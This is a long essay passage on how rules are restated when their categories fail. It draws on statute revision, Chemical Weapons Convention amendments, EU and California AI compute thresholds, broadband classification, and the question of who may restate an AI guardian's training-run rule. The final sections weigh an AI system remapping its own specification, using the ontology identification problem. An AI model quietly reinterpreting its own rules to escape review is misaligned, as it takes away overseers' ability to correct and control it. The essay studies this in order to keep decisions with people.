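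Larger changes can be made first, in a separate Act. When the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, prepared a single code of sentencing law for England and Wales, it found that courts were applying many historical versions of the rules, depending on the date of the offence. Moving most offenders on to the current version was a change of substance. Parliament made that change in the Sentencing (Pre-consolidation Amendments) Act 2020 and restated the amended law in the Sentencing Act 2020 a few months later. A drafter who wanted A's stricter treatment of successive training runs could likewise ask the authorising body to adopt it as an amendment before restating the specification.

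New Zealand makes more use of outside certification. Its Legislation Act 2019, which continues a scheme from 2012, lets the government's drafting office prepare revision bills that modernise old statutes. The President of the Law Commission, the Solicitor-General, a retired judge and the Chief Parliamentary Counsel must all certify that a bill does not change the effect of the law, except in the minor ways the Act permits. The Chief Parliamentary Counsel heads the drafting office, so the certification is not wholly independent. The first statute revised this way, the Contract and Commercial Law Act 2017, replaced a group of older Acts and lists the changes it makes in a schedule.

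American federal law requires similar disclosure. Congress's Office of the Law Revision Counsel restates federal law one subject at a time, and each restatement must conform to the understood policy, intent and purpose of the original Acts. The office may propose corrections of substance, but it must state them separately. When Congress enacts such a restatement, it often adds that courts may not read it as a substantive change. Courts also presume this themselves. In *Fourco Glass Co. v. Transmirra Products Corp.* (1957), the Supreme Court refused to infer a change of law from a change of wording in a revision unless Congress had clearly expressed that intention.

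That presumption has limits, because people also need to rely on the new text. In *United States v. Bowen* (1879), the Supreme Court held that when the words of a revision are plain, judges may not consult the older statutes to check whether Congress made a mistake, an approach under which a clearly worded error becomes law.

The Revised Statutes of 1874, the first official restatement of all general federal law, contained a serious change of substance. Since 1790, American law had allowed only "free white" immigrants to become citizens, and in 1870 Congress added people of African birth or descent. The 1874 text kept the 1870 addition but dropped the words about white persons, apparently by accident. The remaining sentence extended the naturalisation laws to Africans but no longer excluded anyone. Congress had hired a lawyer, Thomas Jefferson Durant, to remove changes of substance after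 its commissioners delivered a draft with too many of them, but he and everyone else missed this one or let it through.

Read literally, the 1874 text no longer contained the racial bar. Congress restored it eight months later, in an Act "to correct errors and to supply omissions", and kept some form of it until 1952. Testing the old and new wording on the same case would have exposed the omission, since a Chinese applicant whom a court had to refuse in 1873 was eligible under the wording of 1874. Because the three-part test measures only fidelity, it would count the accidental version as an error, even though that version was far more just than the one Congress meant to restate.

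The same revision may have permanently changed another statute. An Act of 1871 let people sue those who used state authority to violate their constitutional rights. The revised text referred to rights secured by the Constitution "and laws". In *Maine v. Thiboutot* (1980), a majority of the Supreme Court read the two added words literally and allowed a family to sue over welfare payments due under a federal statute. Three dissenting justices argued that the revision was never meant to extend the Act so far, but after more than a century nobody could ask the revisers.

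### The Chemical Weapons Convention

For treaties the choice of procedure matters even more, because one government can often stop an amendment. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a third of the member states must support a special conference before anyone can consider an amendment. The amendment then needs votes from a majority of all member states, and a single vote against defeats it. It takes effect only when every state that voted for it has ratified it.

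Changes to the treaty's annexes can take a simpler route if they concern only administrative or technical matters. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, evaluates the proposal. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, then recommends that all members adopt or reject it, and the recommendation stands unless a state objects within 90 days. If one does, the full Conference of member states decides on the proposal at its next session, including whether it qualified for the simpler route.

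The treaty settles some classifications in advance. Every change to the Annex on Chemicals, which lists the substances under special control, follows the simpler procedure. Some other provisions can never be changed that way, including the definitions that apply only to challenge inspections, which one state can demand on another's territory.

The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its list of chemicals in 2019. The year before, a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the list had killed a woman in England. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such agents to Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled part of the list. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the Council recommended the proposal in January 2019, one state objected, and in November the Conference ruled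 that the proposal met the requirements and adopted it.

The objector was Russia, which had a rival list of additions. That list also met an objection, after which the four governments held consultations and Russia submitted a modified version (OPCW, *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia dropped its opposition to the Novichok proposal once other states had accepted the Russian list. The Conference adopted both on the same day. The Director-General said afterwards that no state needed to ratify the changes, which would bind all members 180 days after formal notice (OPCW, 2019).

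By the three-part test, these additions were amendments. The treaty already banned the use of any chemical as a weapon, listed or not, as Chemistry World points out, so the additions did not change whether the attack was banned. But listing allowed the OPCW to monitor the substances, down to milligram quantities, so a government with a small research stock of one of them came under new controls. *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (OPCW, 2020) covers the resulting duties. In this treaty, "technical" therefore describes changes that the members agreed in advance to make easily, some of which have real effects. An authorising body could delegate minor amendments to a guardian's experts in the same way, provided that nobody presents them as restatements.

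A dispute over the phrase "produced by synthesis" is closer to the problem of training runs. Each member state must declare any site that, in the previous year, produced by synthesis more than 200 tonnes of unlisted discrete organic chemicals, a class that covers most carbon compounds. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a plant making a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014) recounts that negotiators in the late 1980s focused mainly on the processes used to make nerve and blister agents. Companies were already using microbes and enzymes to make many chemicals, and this has become more common since. It was unclear whether fermentation counted as synthesis.

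In 1997 the OPCW's Conference decided that biological processes count as production for listed chemicals. A year later it consulted its Scientific Advisory Board about unlisted chemicals, but tried to keep the decision for itself. The OPCW's *Meaning of “Production by Synthesis” in Part IX of the Verification Annex* (1998) confined the scientists to the technical implications and told them not to recommend anything or prejudge any decision. By 2012 the Board had nevertheless recommended that any process designed to form a chemical substance should count. Its working group, whose terms of reference by then included the meaning of “production by synthesis”, added that exemptions might be justified for producers of alcoholic drinks and biofuels. The OPCW's *Survey on Biomediated Processes* (2016) reports that the Board stood by its recommendation when asked to reconsider.

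In the OPCW's *Results of the Survey on Biomediated Processes* (2017), 12 of the 32 states that replied already declared sites regardless of the process used, and 17 did not. According to the survey, the broad reading would add 2,904 sites that make food and drink, but only about 60 sites if states exempted food, drink and biofuels. Governments did not even agree on what a biological process was. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Fourth Session* (2016) notes that some definitions included fermentation but excluded fermentation with an enzyme catalyst, although enzymes catalyse the reactions in both.

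Both readings pass the first part of the test, because they agree about conventional chemical plants, but they differ on the second. If the aim of the declarations is to let inspectors watch plants that could make weapons, the broad reading covers thousands of sites that hardly matter, while the narrow one can omit a drug factory that relies on engineered microbes. The broad reading with exemptions fits this aim best, but chemistry does not determine which sites to exempt. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018) acknowledged that any exemption or new threshold would depend on how relevant each type of site was to the treaty's purpose.

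In February 2023, more than 24 years after the Conference first consulted the Board, the Director-General still called for an in-depth examination of new production technologies and their effect on verification (OPCW, *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board*, 2023). The Conference had protected its right to decide, but while it made no decision, each government applied the reading it preferred. For AI systems that learn continuously, the equivalent would be to let every operator define "training run" for itself.

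### Who decides what to call a change

Whether a change is labeled a remapping or an amendment determines the procedure, so whoever chooses the label has considerable power over the outcome. Letting drafters label their own changes seems acceptable for corrections of spelling and numbering, but for little else. Drafters know the new wording best, and letting them choose saves time. But honest drafters overlook departures from the original, as the restatements of 1874 and A both show, and a drafter who prefers B has an incentive to call it a faithful restatement. Outsiders may also never learn of the change, a risk that already exists with AI developers' own safety policies.

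An independent classifier, such as the British joint committee or New Zealand's certifiers, has less reason to hide a change but may still miss one. New Zealand's certifiers are lawyers, which suits statutes. A classifier for a guardian would need both legal and engineering expertise, because lawyers alone might not work out that C exempts the fleet, and engineers alone might not notice that A alters a settled legal duty.

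Whoever classifies changes as remappings or amendments would also need protection from those who dislike the answers. In the United States Senate, most controversial bills need 60 votes to overcome opponents who refuse to end debate, but certain budget measures can pass with a simple majority. The Parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on which provisions qualify. In 2001 the majority leader, Trent Lott, dismissed the Parliamentarian, Robert Dove, after his advice had obstructed the majority's budget and tax plans. A classifier whom the remapping authority can dismiss will face the same pressure.

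Treating any contested change as an amendment would remove the need for a trusted classifier, since anyone who noticed a hidden change could send it to the authorising body. But it would also let any objector delay a change, and sometimes veto it. If Russia's objection had turned the Novichok proposal into an amendment, Russia could have defeated it with one vote. Instead, the objection only moved the proposal from silent approval to the Conference, which can decide by a two-thirds majority when it fails to reach consensus. The changes took effect in June 2020, about eight months later than they might have without the objection. Under a related rule in the treaty, if members disagree about whether a question is one of substance or procedure, the Conference treats it as one of substance unless two-thirds decide otherwise.

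If there is a guardian, the rule that applies during a dispute determines who gains by objecting. The operator gains by contesting every proposed wording if its fleet may keep learning until the dispute ends, but its competitors gain if it has to freeze the weights. An objection alone should therefore not be enough to change the procedure.

The most promising arrangement is probably one in which the drafter proposes a label and lists the departures, and an independent classifier checks both. An objector would have to name a particular case and show either that its verdict has changed, or that another wording would serve the recorded purpose equally well but lead to a different verdict. Only that case would go to the authorising body, and the parts of the restatement that do not depend on it would take effect. The developer with two smaller runs could then challenge A, and the fleet's operator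 could contest the twelve-month window, but neither could suspend the licence requirement for an ordinary run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the classifier cannot decide, it should call the change an amendment, because wrongly calling it a remapping would take away the authorising body's chance to decide, which is worse than wasting its time.

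## Choosing which people or institutions may remap

Two honest drafters can follow the recorded purpose of the training-run rule and still disagree about when the fleet needs a licence. If they count every operation, it needs one soon, but if they count only the one per cent of operations that depend on the learning, it can run for decades without one. Somebody has to choose between these two ways of counting, and most people who hear about the choice will think it is a technical detail.

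Five obvious candidates could hold this power: the authorising body, an expert body it delegates to, a court or other independent interpreter, the developer that wrote the specification, and a panel of the public. The holder should have some claim to be obeyed, understand the technology and act while the decision still matters. It also helps if the holder gains nothing from a looser rule. None of the five does well on all four criteria.

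| Holder | Legitimacy | Technical competence | Speed | Gains from a looser rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising body | High | Low without advisers | Slow | Not directly, but its members face lobbying |
| Delegated expert body | Borrowed from the authorising body | High | Moderate | Sometimes, through members' employers or careers |
| Court | Moderate | Low | Slow, and only when someone sues | No |
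| Developer | Low | Highest | Fast | Yes |
| Deliberating public | High if the panel is representative | Low on wording, adequate on purposes | Slow | Rarely |

These ratings are rough judgements, and the rules on appointment and funding could change several of them.

### The authorising body

If the body that adopted a rule also restates it, the difference between remapping and amendment matters much less, because that body may do either. Nobody can bypass that body by presenting an amendment as a restatement, and people who dislike the result know whom to petition or vote out.

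When a legislature restates a rule twenty years after adopting it, most of its members are new, and it has no duty to keep the bargain their predecessors struck. Once the text is open to revision, developers will ask for a higher limit and their critics for a lower one, and the authorising body may well settle on a new compromise. It has every right to do so, but anyone who relied on the old rule will then lose the continuity that a remapping is meant to provide.

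More often, the body with the authority to remap does not act. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention reserved the right to decide what "production by synthesis" means, then left the question open for more than 24 years. The United States Congress has likewise not settled the legal status of broadband providers. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) describes several bills that would have written basic duties for these providers into the lightly regulated part of the communications statute, and others that would have moved them into the heavily regulated part. None became law. When the authorising body does not act, the power to remap passes in practice to whoever applies the old wording from day to day.

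### A delegated expert body

Delegation is supposed to avoid that paralysis. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes an unusually explicit delegation on a subject close to the invented training-run rule. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer of such a model has extra duties, such as testing it for serious risks and reporting incidents. The Act directs the European Commission, the EU's executive, to change this threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, using a list of criteria that includes model size, training data, benchmark results and number of users, and it may update that list.

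The Commission makes these changes by "delegated act", a kind of secondary law. It first consults experts named by the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can block the change, but Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those absent, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. Either can also revoke the whole delegation, which runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal. Developers and citizens have no veto, but they can lobby, and some of them could ask the EU's courts to annul an act that exceeds the Commission's powers.

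The Commission can therefore replace 10²⁵ with another number fairly easily, but it is less clear whether it can redefine what is being counted. The Act lets it amend thresholds and supplement "benchmarks and indicators", but the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of any law for the legislature. A lawyer could argue that a new definition of training, written for systems that never stop learning, is either a supplement or an essential element.

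Meanwhile, the Commission can say how it interprets the existing wording. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the operative text, counts the computation used to improve a model "prior to deployment". On that wording, almost nothing the fleet learns in service would count. But guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 define a single model more broadly. They treat a model's life as starting with its large initial training run and including the same developer's later work on it, even after release, which suggests that later learning might count. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but developers have good reason to follow them because the Commission could start imposing fines in August 2026 under the Act's timetable. Parliament and the Council have no three-month veto over guidelines, so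 a change in the concept gets less supervision than a change in the number, which everyone would notice, even though the change in the concept may matter more.

California took a more cautious approach in SB 53, a law on the largest AI models that took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the total expressly includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" as well as the original run. That settles how to count a large run followed by fine-tuning. It is harder to say whether a fleet's constant small changes to itself are modifications that the developer makes.

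Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that a definition will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it. These are sensible criteria for anyone who restates a technical rule. The second would count against the one-per-cent reading of the fleet, because only the operator could easily work out which operations depend on the learning. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, but no definition changes until the legislature passes a bill.

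In the EU, a change takes effect unless the legislature objects, whereas in California the old definition stays until the legislature changes it. The EU arrangement is better where categories are likely to fail, provided the delegated power covers concepts as well as numbers. California's is safer if the main worry is that officials will quietly rewrite the law.

Members of expert bodies usually come from the field they oversee, as most of the stem-cell society's working group did, and may sincerely share its assumptions about which risks are serious. They may also decide a question of values while answering a technical one. An engineer who says that the fleet "really" uses only one per cent of its operations for training has given a defensible answer about computing, but has also decided that nobody will review the fleet until the 2050s. The Commission is a partial exception because it is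 a political executive advised by specialists. A parliament can hold it to account for such a choice, but it is also more exposed to political pressure.

### Courts and other independent interpreters

Judges with tenure and fixed salaries gain nothing from a looser rule, and they have long experience applying old words to new things. American constitutional law has produced the most developed theories of how to do this faithfully.

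Lessig (1993) observes in *Fidelity in Translation* that judges have often changed their reading of the Constitution when nobody had changed its text. He argues that meaning depends on both text and context, so a faithful reader must sometimes read the same words differently once the context has changed. In *Translating the Constitution*, a review of Lessig's later book on the subject, Balkin (2020) explains that the judge first works out what the text meant in its original setting, then looks for a reading with an equivalent meaning in the present one. The aim is to reproduce in today's setting what the framers' choice achieved in theirs, rather than to ask what they would say if they were alive.

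*Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace* (Lessig, 1996) uses the standard example of wiretapping. The Fourth Amendment protects people, houses, papers and effects against unreasonable searches. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), federal agents had listened to telephone calls without entering anyone's home. The Supreme Court found no violation, and Chief Justice Taft reasoned that the Amendment was meant to limit trespass on property. A translator would reply that in 1791 a rule against trespass protected private conversation, because an official had to come close to overhear it. Once telephones could be tapped, the same protection needed a different rule. The Court reversed its position in *Katz v. United States* (1967), which required a warrant to listen in on a public telephone booth.

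Lessig also considers cases that more closely resemble an ontological shift. According to Balkin, he distinguishes mere changes in technology from cases where a deep assumption or conceptual foundation of the authors' design later failed. In those cases, courts have to find some way to compensate. The training-run rule rested on such an assumption, that learning stops before use begins.

Translation gives the interpreter wide discretion. Balkin points out that Lessig's method preserves purpose and structure, described fairly abstractly, and may depart from the text to do so. He thinks it is closer to "creative paraphrase" than to literary translation, in which the translator pores over individual words. If a court describes the purpose of the training-run rule as "outside review of unusually capable models", the fleet needs a licence. If it describes the purpose as "keeping AI safe", it could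 justify almost any wording. A purpose that the authorising body recorded in specific terms would limit this discretion, which is another reason to record it.

A second limit in Lessig's account is that judges owe fidelity to their role as well as to meaning, and may abandon a faithful translation if pursuing it would make them look like politicians. On his reading, the Supreme Court did this during the New Deal of the 1930s, when it stopped trying to preserve the old limits on federal power. A court with remapping authority might likewise avoid the most contested residual cases, where people most need a decision.

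*An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) gives a narrower account of what judges preserve, which is the balance between the police and the people they investigate. Kerr argues that courts respond to new technology by restoring the earlier balance. When a tool makes evidence much easier to get, the Supreme Court tends to tighten the rules. It required police to get a warrant before pointing a thermal imager at a house. When technology helps criminals, the Court tends to loosen the rules. Cars let criminals move evidence quickly, so police may search a car without a warrant. Kerr compares judges to a driver who holds a steady speed over hills by pressing and easing the accelerator.

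Applying equilibrium-adjustment to the fleet would mean asking how much outside review applied to capable systems before continuous learning, then choosing the wording that restores it, which would probably require a licence after 100 days. But equilibrium-adjustment would also justify lowering the limit when better algorithms make smaller runs just as dangerous, and that is plainly an amendment. The distinction doesn't matter for Kerr's theory because the word "unreasonable" in the Fourth Amendment leaves judges to set the level of protection, whereas a specification that states a number has already set it. Translation has a milder version of the same problem, so neither theory can serve as a standard for remapping unless the authorising body first confines the interpreter to residual cases.

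Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, argues that most of Kerr's examples do not support the theory well, and that a theory built on restoring an earlier balance is a form of originalism, with all of originalism's problems. An important problem here is that somebody has to say what the original balance was, and a technology only a few years old may never have had a settled one.

The more basic objection is that judges should not update rules at all. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018; text at FindLaw), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a 1937 tax on railway workers' "money remuneration" did not cover stock options, because "money" in 1937 meant a medium of exchange and stock is not one. Justice Gorsuch wrote that there would be no point in putting laws in writing if their meaning could shift with the latest judicial whim. He added, in a passage quoted in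 RSM's *High Court opines on how to read tax statutes*, that only Congress has the competence, democratic legitimacy and constitutional authority to revise statutes for new problems.

That position allows more change than it first appears to. Gorsuch accepted that an electronic transfer of wages counts as money, even if such transfers were rare in 1937, because the meaning of "medium of exchange" stays fixed while the things that serve as one can change. This approach works well for new members of a working category, but helps less when the category itself breaks up. Justice Breyer's dissent hinted at this problem. He noted that an employee cannot hand a grocer a paycheck any more than stock, and that about half of these railways' employees had used a method that sold the stock at once and paid the proceeds into their bank accounts. If the features that made something money no longer occurred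 together, the 1937 meaning might not give an answer. The original meaning of the licensing rule certainly gives none for the fleet, so a judge who refuses to update the rule still has to choose whether the operator needs a licence.

Judges could also wait to rule on a new technology until its use has settled, as Kerr recommends. An early mistake can last a long time, and it took 39 years to get from *Olmstead* to *Katz*. He also thinks waiting encourages legislatures to act, whereas even a tentative ruling persuades them that the courts have dealt with the matter. An early rule can also become hard to apply. The Court limited its thermal-imaging rule to devices "not in general public use", but within a decade shops were selling heat-sensing thermometers for about $50, and it became unclear whether police still needed a warrant. Justice Scalia, who wrote that decision, later rejected deliberate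 caution in another case, arguing that a court has a duty to decide the dispute before it. A guardian must either let the fleet run or stop it while the judges wait, so it can follow Kerr's advice only if it has an interim rule.

### Who decides what broadband is

American regulators and judges disagreed for more than two decades about how to apply two categories in a 1996 statute, and for most of that time nobody had settled who had final authority to decide. The case is only an analogy for restating an AI safety specification, because the dispute was over which category a new service belonged in, and some of those involved never thought the categories had failed.

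The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes a "telecommunications service" from an "information service". A telecommunications service offers the public a way to transmit information of their choosing "without change in the form or content". An information service offers a way to acquire, store, process or retrieve information "via telecommunications". Providers of telecommunications services are common carriers, like railways, and must charge reasonable and non-discriminatory rates, while providers of information services are only lightly regulated.

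In 1996 a household usually dialled an internet company over a line that belonged to a separate telephone company. The Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) recounts that in 1998 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that applies the statute, classified internet access as an information service and high-speed transmission over telephone lines, considered separately, as a telecommunications service. Cable companies then began to sell both as a single product over their own wires. This combined features that used to be separate, the reverse of what happened to the training run.

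The FCC ruled in 2002 that the cable companies' package was only an information service, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in *Brand X* (2005). Under the *Chevron* doctrine (1984), courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Court found the word "offering" ambiguous, because a company that sells internet access might be offering one finished product or might also be offering the transmission inside it. The FCC could therefore choose either reading, and could switch later if it gave adequate reasons.

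In 2015, under President Obama, the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and used the resulting powers to impose "net neutrality", which forbids providers from blocking or slowing lawful content. After President Trump took office, it returned to the earlier classification and dropped the rules. In April 2024, under President Biden, it reclassified broadband again and restored them. The federal appeals court in Washington had upheld both the 2015 order and its reversal as permissible readings of the same sentence.

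Two months after the 2024 order, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute for themselves. The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, heard the challenges to the 2024 order, suspended it in August 2024 and struck it down on 2 January 2025. The judges reasoned that a provider that connects people to Netflix or Facebook offers an information service, because it at least offers the capability to retrieve information stored there. The FCC objected that a telephone company would then be offering an information service too, because callers get information from each other. The judges answered that the statute means information in some recorded form, and that a telephone company merely carries what a speaker creates. They thought their ruling could "end the FCC's vacillations".

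Four public interest groups announced in August 2025 that they would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won't Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025). That left any change to Congress or a later case, and shifted some power to the states. The Congressional Research Service notes that California, Washington and New York had adopted their own net neutrality rules, and that the FCC probably cannot override them, because an agency with no authority over a subject cannot stop the states from regulating it.

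Providers therefore faced four classifications in 22 years, all of them arguable, under wording that Congress never changed. Checking only whether a reading is reasonable doesn't settle the choice between two wordings that agree on the old cases, and if the holder answers to whoever won the last election, the choice will follow elections. The problem was worse because one reading gave the FCC far more power than the other. A regulator may benefit from a stricter rule, just as a developer benefits from a looser one.

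The courts brought some stability when three judges fixed the meaning of the categories using dictionaries from the 1990s and the agency's early practice. Those sources are good evidence of what Congress meant by "capability" in 1996, but weaker evidence of what it would have wanted once the two businesses merged. If Congress had said in 1996 who should reclassify services as the technology changed, and by what standard, the later fights would have been more about the merits of each change and less about jurisdiction. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, within limits that the courts enforce, but an ambiguous word is no longer enough to confer it.

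For a guardian system, the equivalent mistake would be to define "training run" carefully in the specification without naming who may restate the definition. The operator's engineers would then restate it in a software update, an outside expert panel might dispute their reading, and a court would eventually decide which of them had held the power to do so.

### The developer that wrote the specification

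AI developers already write most of the specifications that govern their systems, and they revise them freely. There is a good case for this, because the developer is usually the first to see that a category has failed, knows why its staff chose each phrase, and can publish a correction within days. Nobody else needs a say in a company's own rules about tone or style.

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its Claude models should think and behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic says that it expects to revise the document and that parts of it may later look mistaken. The constitution leaves much of the everyday interpretation to the model, which raises the separate question of whether an AI system may remap its own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for dangerous capabilities, has a more formal procedure for revision. Under the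 May 2025 version, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint board members and has no financial stake in the company.

OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is its Model Spec. The company put the text in the public domain in 2025, so anyone may copy or adapt it, but OpenAI alone decides which version its models learn from. OpenAI also writes the rules at the top of the document's hierarchy, which neither business customers nor users can override. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, commits the company to discussing improvements every six months. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews any change before the company adopts it, and the company publishes updates "where appropriate".

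These procedures differ in how many people inside the company must agree, and Anthropic's also gives a say to a partly independent trust. None of them gives an outsider a veto or distinguishes between restating a commitment and changing it. That may be tolerable while a specification binds only the company that wrote it, but it is much less tolerable when a guardian enforces the specification against a system that earns the company money. By adopting the one-per-cent count, the fleet's operator would save the cost of a licence and perhaps months of delay, and its engineers might sincerely believe that the count was more accurate.

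The law has begun to limit this freedom slightly. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This prevents them from making important changes silently, but the developer first judges which changes are material, and a well-written justification for the one-per-cent count would satisfy the requirement.

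Developers can also gain from strictness. A company with a large legal department may welcome a rule that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, and a company that sells frozen models might press for the strictest reading of the specification on continuous learning. Giving the power to an association of developers would therefore leave a bias towards whichever business model had the most votes.

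### A deliberating public

Specifications determine how much risk people must accept, which is a reason to ask the people who bear that risk. A panel chosen by lot and given time to hear evidence has a stronger claim to represent them than any expert committee, and few of its members would profit from the fleet.

In October 2024 ARIA, the British agency behind the "gatekeeper" programme, called for proposals for research on how to do this. It offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for projects of up to 18 months, with work planned to start in March 2025. One question was which tools would best help representative groups deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable levels of risk. Another was how to use formal bargaining methods to combine the preferences of people who cannot agree. A third concerned "societal risk curves", which regulators already use for nuclear power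 and aviation to plot how often accidents of a given size may happen. ARIA planned another £1 million for a later phase on how such systems affect society.

The agency kept this strand when it changed course. In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that success would mean specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". ARIA's project page lists more than twenty mathematical projects by name but no team or finding from the deliberation strand. The programme has produced a good list of questions, but there is no public evidence yet that its methods work for writing a specification, let alone restating one.

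AI companies have run smaller exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's list performed about as well as one trained on the company's and showed less social bias on a standard test. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, compared their answers with its Model Spec, and changed some passages where the two disagreed.

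In both cases the company kept the decisive steps for itself. Anthropic's researchers had to merge duplicate statements and rewrite them in a form suitable for training, which is itself a small remapping. OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on. These exercises show that ordinary people can supply usable principles, but neither company asked a panel to restate a technical rule when its categories fail, so they give little evidence about whether a panel could.

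A panel would probably do badly if asked to vote on which of the two ways of counting the fleet's operations to use. Its members would depend on whichever expert explained the difference, and whoever wrote the question would have most of the influence. The panel could do better at deciding whether outside review should follow a system that grows more capable in use, even if that delays improvements people want. Biologists likewise have no special authority on which purpose of the 14-day rule should come first. A public panel could rank such purposes when the authorising body adopts a rule, years before anyone has a financial stake in a particular residual case.

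### Dividing the power

Each holder has a different weakness, so it makes sense to give them different parts of the job. The most familiar division lets experts draft and gives the authorising body a veto, as the EU does with delegated acts. The drafters have to anticipate objections, and the authorising body does not need to write anything or even understand every detail. But if the authorising body is busy, it will let drafts through unread, and a high voting threshold makes a veto rare even when members are paying attention. The alternative is to require the body to vote in favour of a draft before it takes effect, but that vote may never take place.

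The default could depend on whether the new wording keeps the fleet under review. A draft that does would take effect after 90 days unless the authorising body vetoed it. A draft that let the fleet run unreviewed would need a positive vote. An operator could then gain nothing from the authorising body's inaction, however much the operator had influenced the experts. This rule assumes that too much review is a smaller mistake than too little, and the authorising body should decide openly whether it accepts that assumption when it adopts the specification. The rule also gives an agency in the FCC's position an easy way to expand its own powers, so someone independent would need to check the drafts that keep the fleet under review.

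A court or arbitrator could hear complaints that a draft had changed a settled verdict or gone beyond the recorded purpose, and could send the draft back with reasons. It would not write its own wording, so the judges would stay independent and would not have to choose between two methods of counting operations. The developer would supply logs and measurements and could comment on drafts, but would have no vote. Its engineers may be the only people who know how many of the fleet's operations depend on learning, so its duty to disclose matters more than its right to comment.

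National constitutions rule out some of these designs. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the United States Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision on its own. A federal law that copied the European veto would fail for that reason. To cancel a decision, Congress would have to pass a resolution in both chambers and send it to the President. A treaty organisation or a company could adopt the veto because this limit would not apply to it.

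Every additional stage delays the new wording. If experts need six months to draft it, the authorising body three to consider it and a court three more, the fleet will have learned for another year and passed the limit more than three times over before the wording binds anyone. The interim rule therefore has to cover the whole process, including appeals. The specification should also set a deadline for each stage and name who decides instead if a holder misses it. For instance, if the experts don't produce a draft in time, the authorising body could impose for a year the strictest wording that agrees with every settled case, which would give the operator a reason to supply its logs promptly.

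## Letting the AI system remap its own specification

Human procedures for restating a rule are slow, but the guardian could draft a new wording within minutes. It may also understand the new concepts better than any official does, because it has to model continuous learners accurately to watch them and may have found the new categories itself.

Another argument for letting the guardian decide is that if the old rule has exactly one correct translation into the new concepts, the translator has little discretion to abuse, so accuracy matters more than legitimacy. Converting miles into kilometres, for example, doesn't require a mandate from voters. The argument's strength depends on how often the old rule and the new world model leave only one answer. Researchers have worked on that question for more than a decade, mostly as a problem about an AI system's own goals.

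### Finding diamonds in a new physics

The ontology identification problem is how to keep a goal referring to the same things in the world after an AI system's representation of the world changes. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal looks precise because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the designers know chemistry but not nuclear physics. In their world model, atoms have no parts, each atom has a type number, and carbon is type 6. A short program can then measure the amount of diamond by counting type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

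Later experiments show that atoms have parts. An AI that can only consider universes built from partless atoms would conclude that its universe contains a gigantic computer, itself made of partless atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the AI's camera records. This is the simplest universe of that kind that fits the experiments. The AI would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation and ignore the diamonds its designers cared about. A guardian that describes the fleet as millions of tiny training runs would make a similar mistake.

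A sensible AI would instead redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and describes a general formula for it as an open problem. The redefinition seems unavoidable for ordinary carbon. Carbon-14 is less clear, because it has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Defining carbon as "six protons" includes it, while "six protons and six neutrons" leaves it out. If the old model sorted atoms only by how they bond, it already counted carbon-14 as carbon, and the narrower definition would exclude it. If the old model sorted them by both bonds and weight, its criteria conflict and someone has to choose between them.

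Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities has implicitly decided whether chimpanzees count, and that decision would still be necessary even if we knew every fact about their brains. Rebinding a term can therefore settle a question of value. The entry suggests separating routine rebinding, such as mapping "carbon" to ordinary carbon atoms, from finding edge cases and asking people about them. In the terms used here, the AI would translate the shared cases and refer the residual ones to people.

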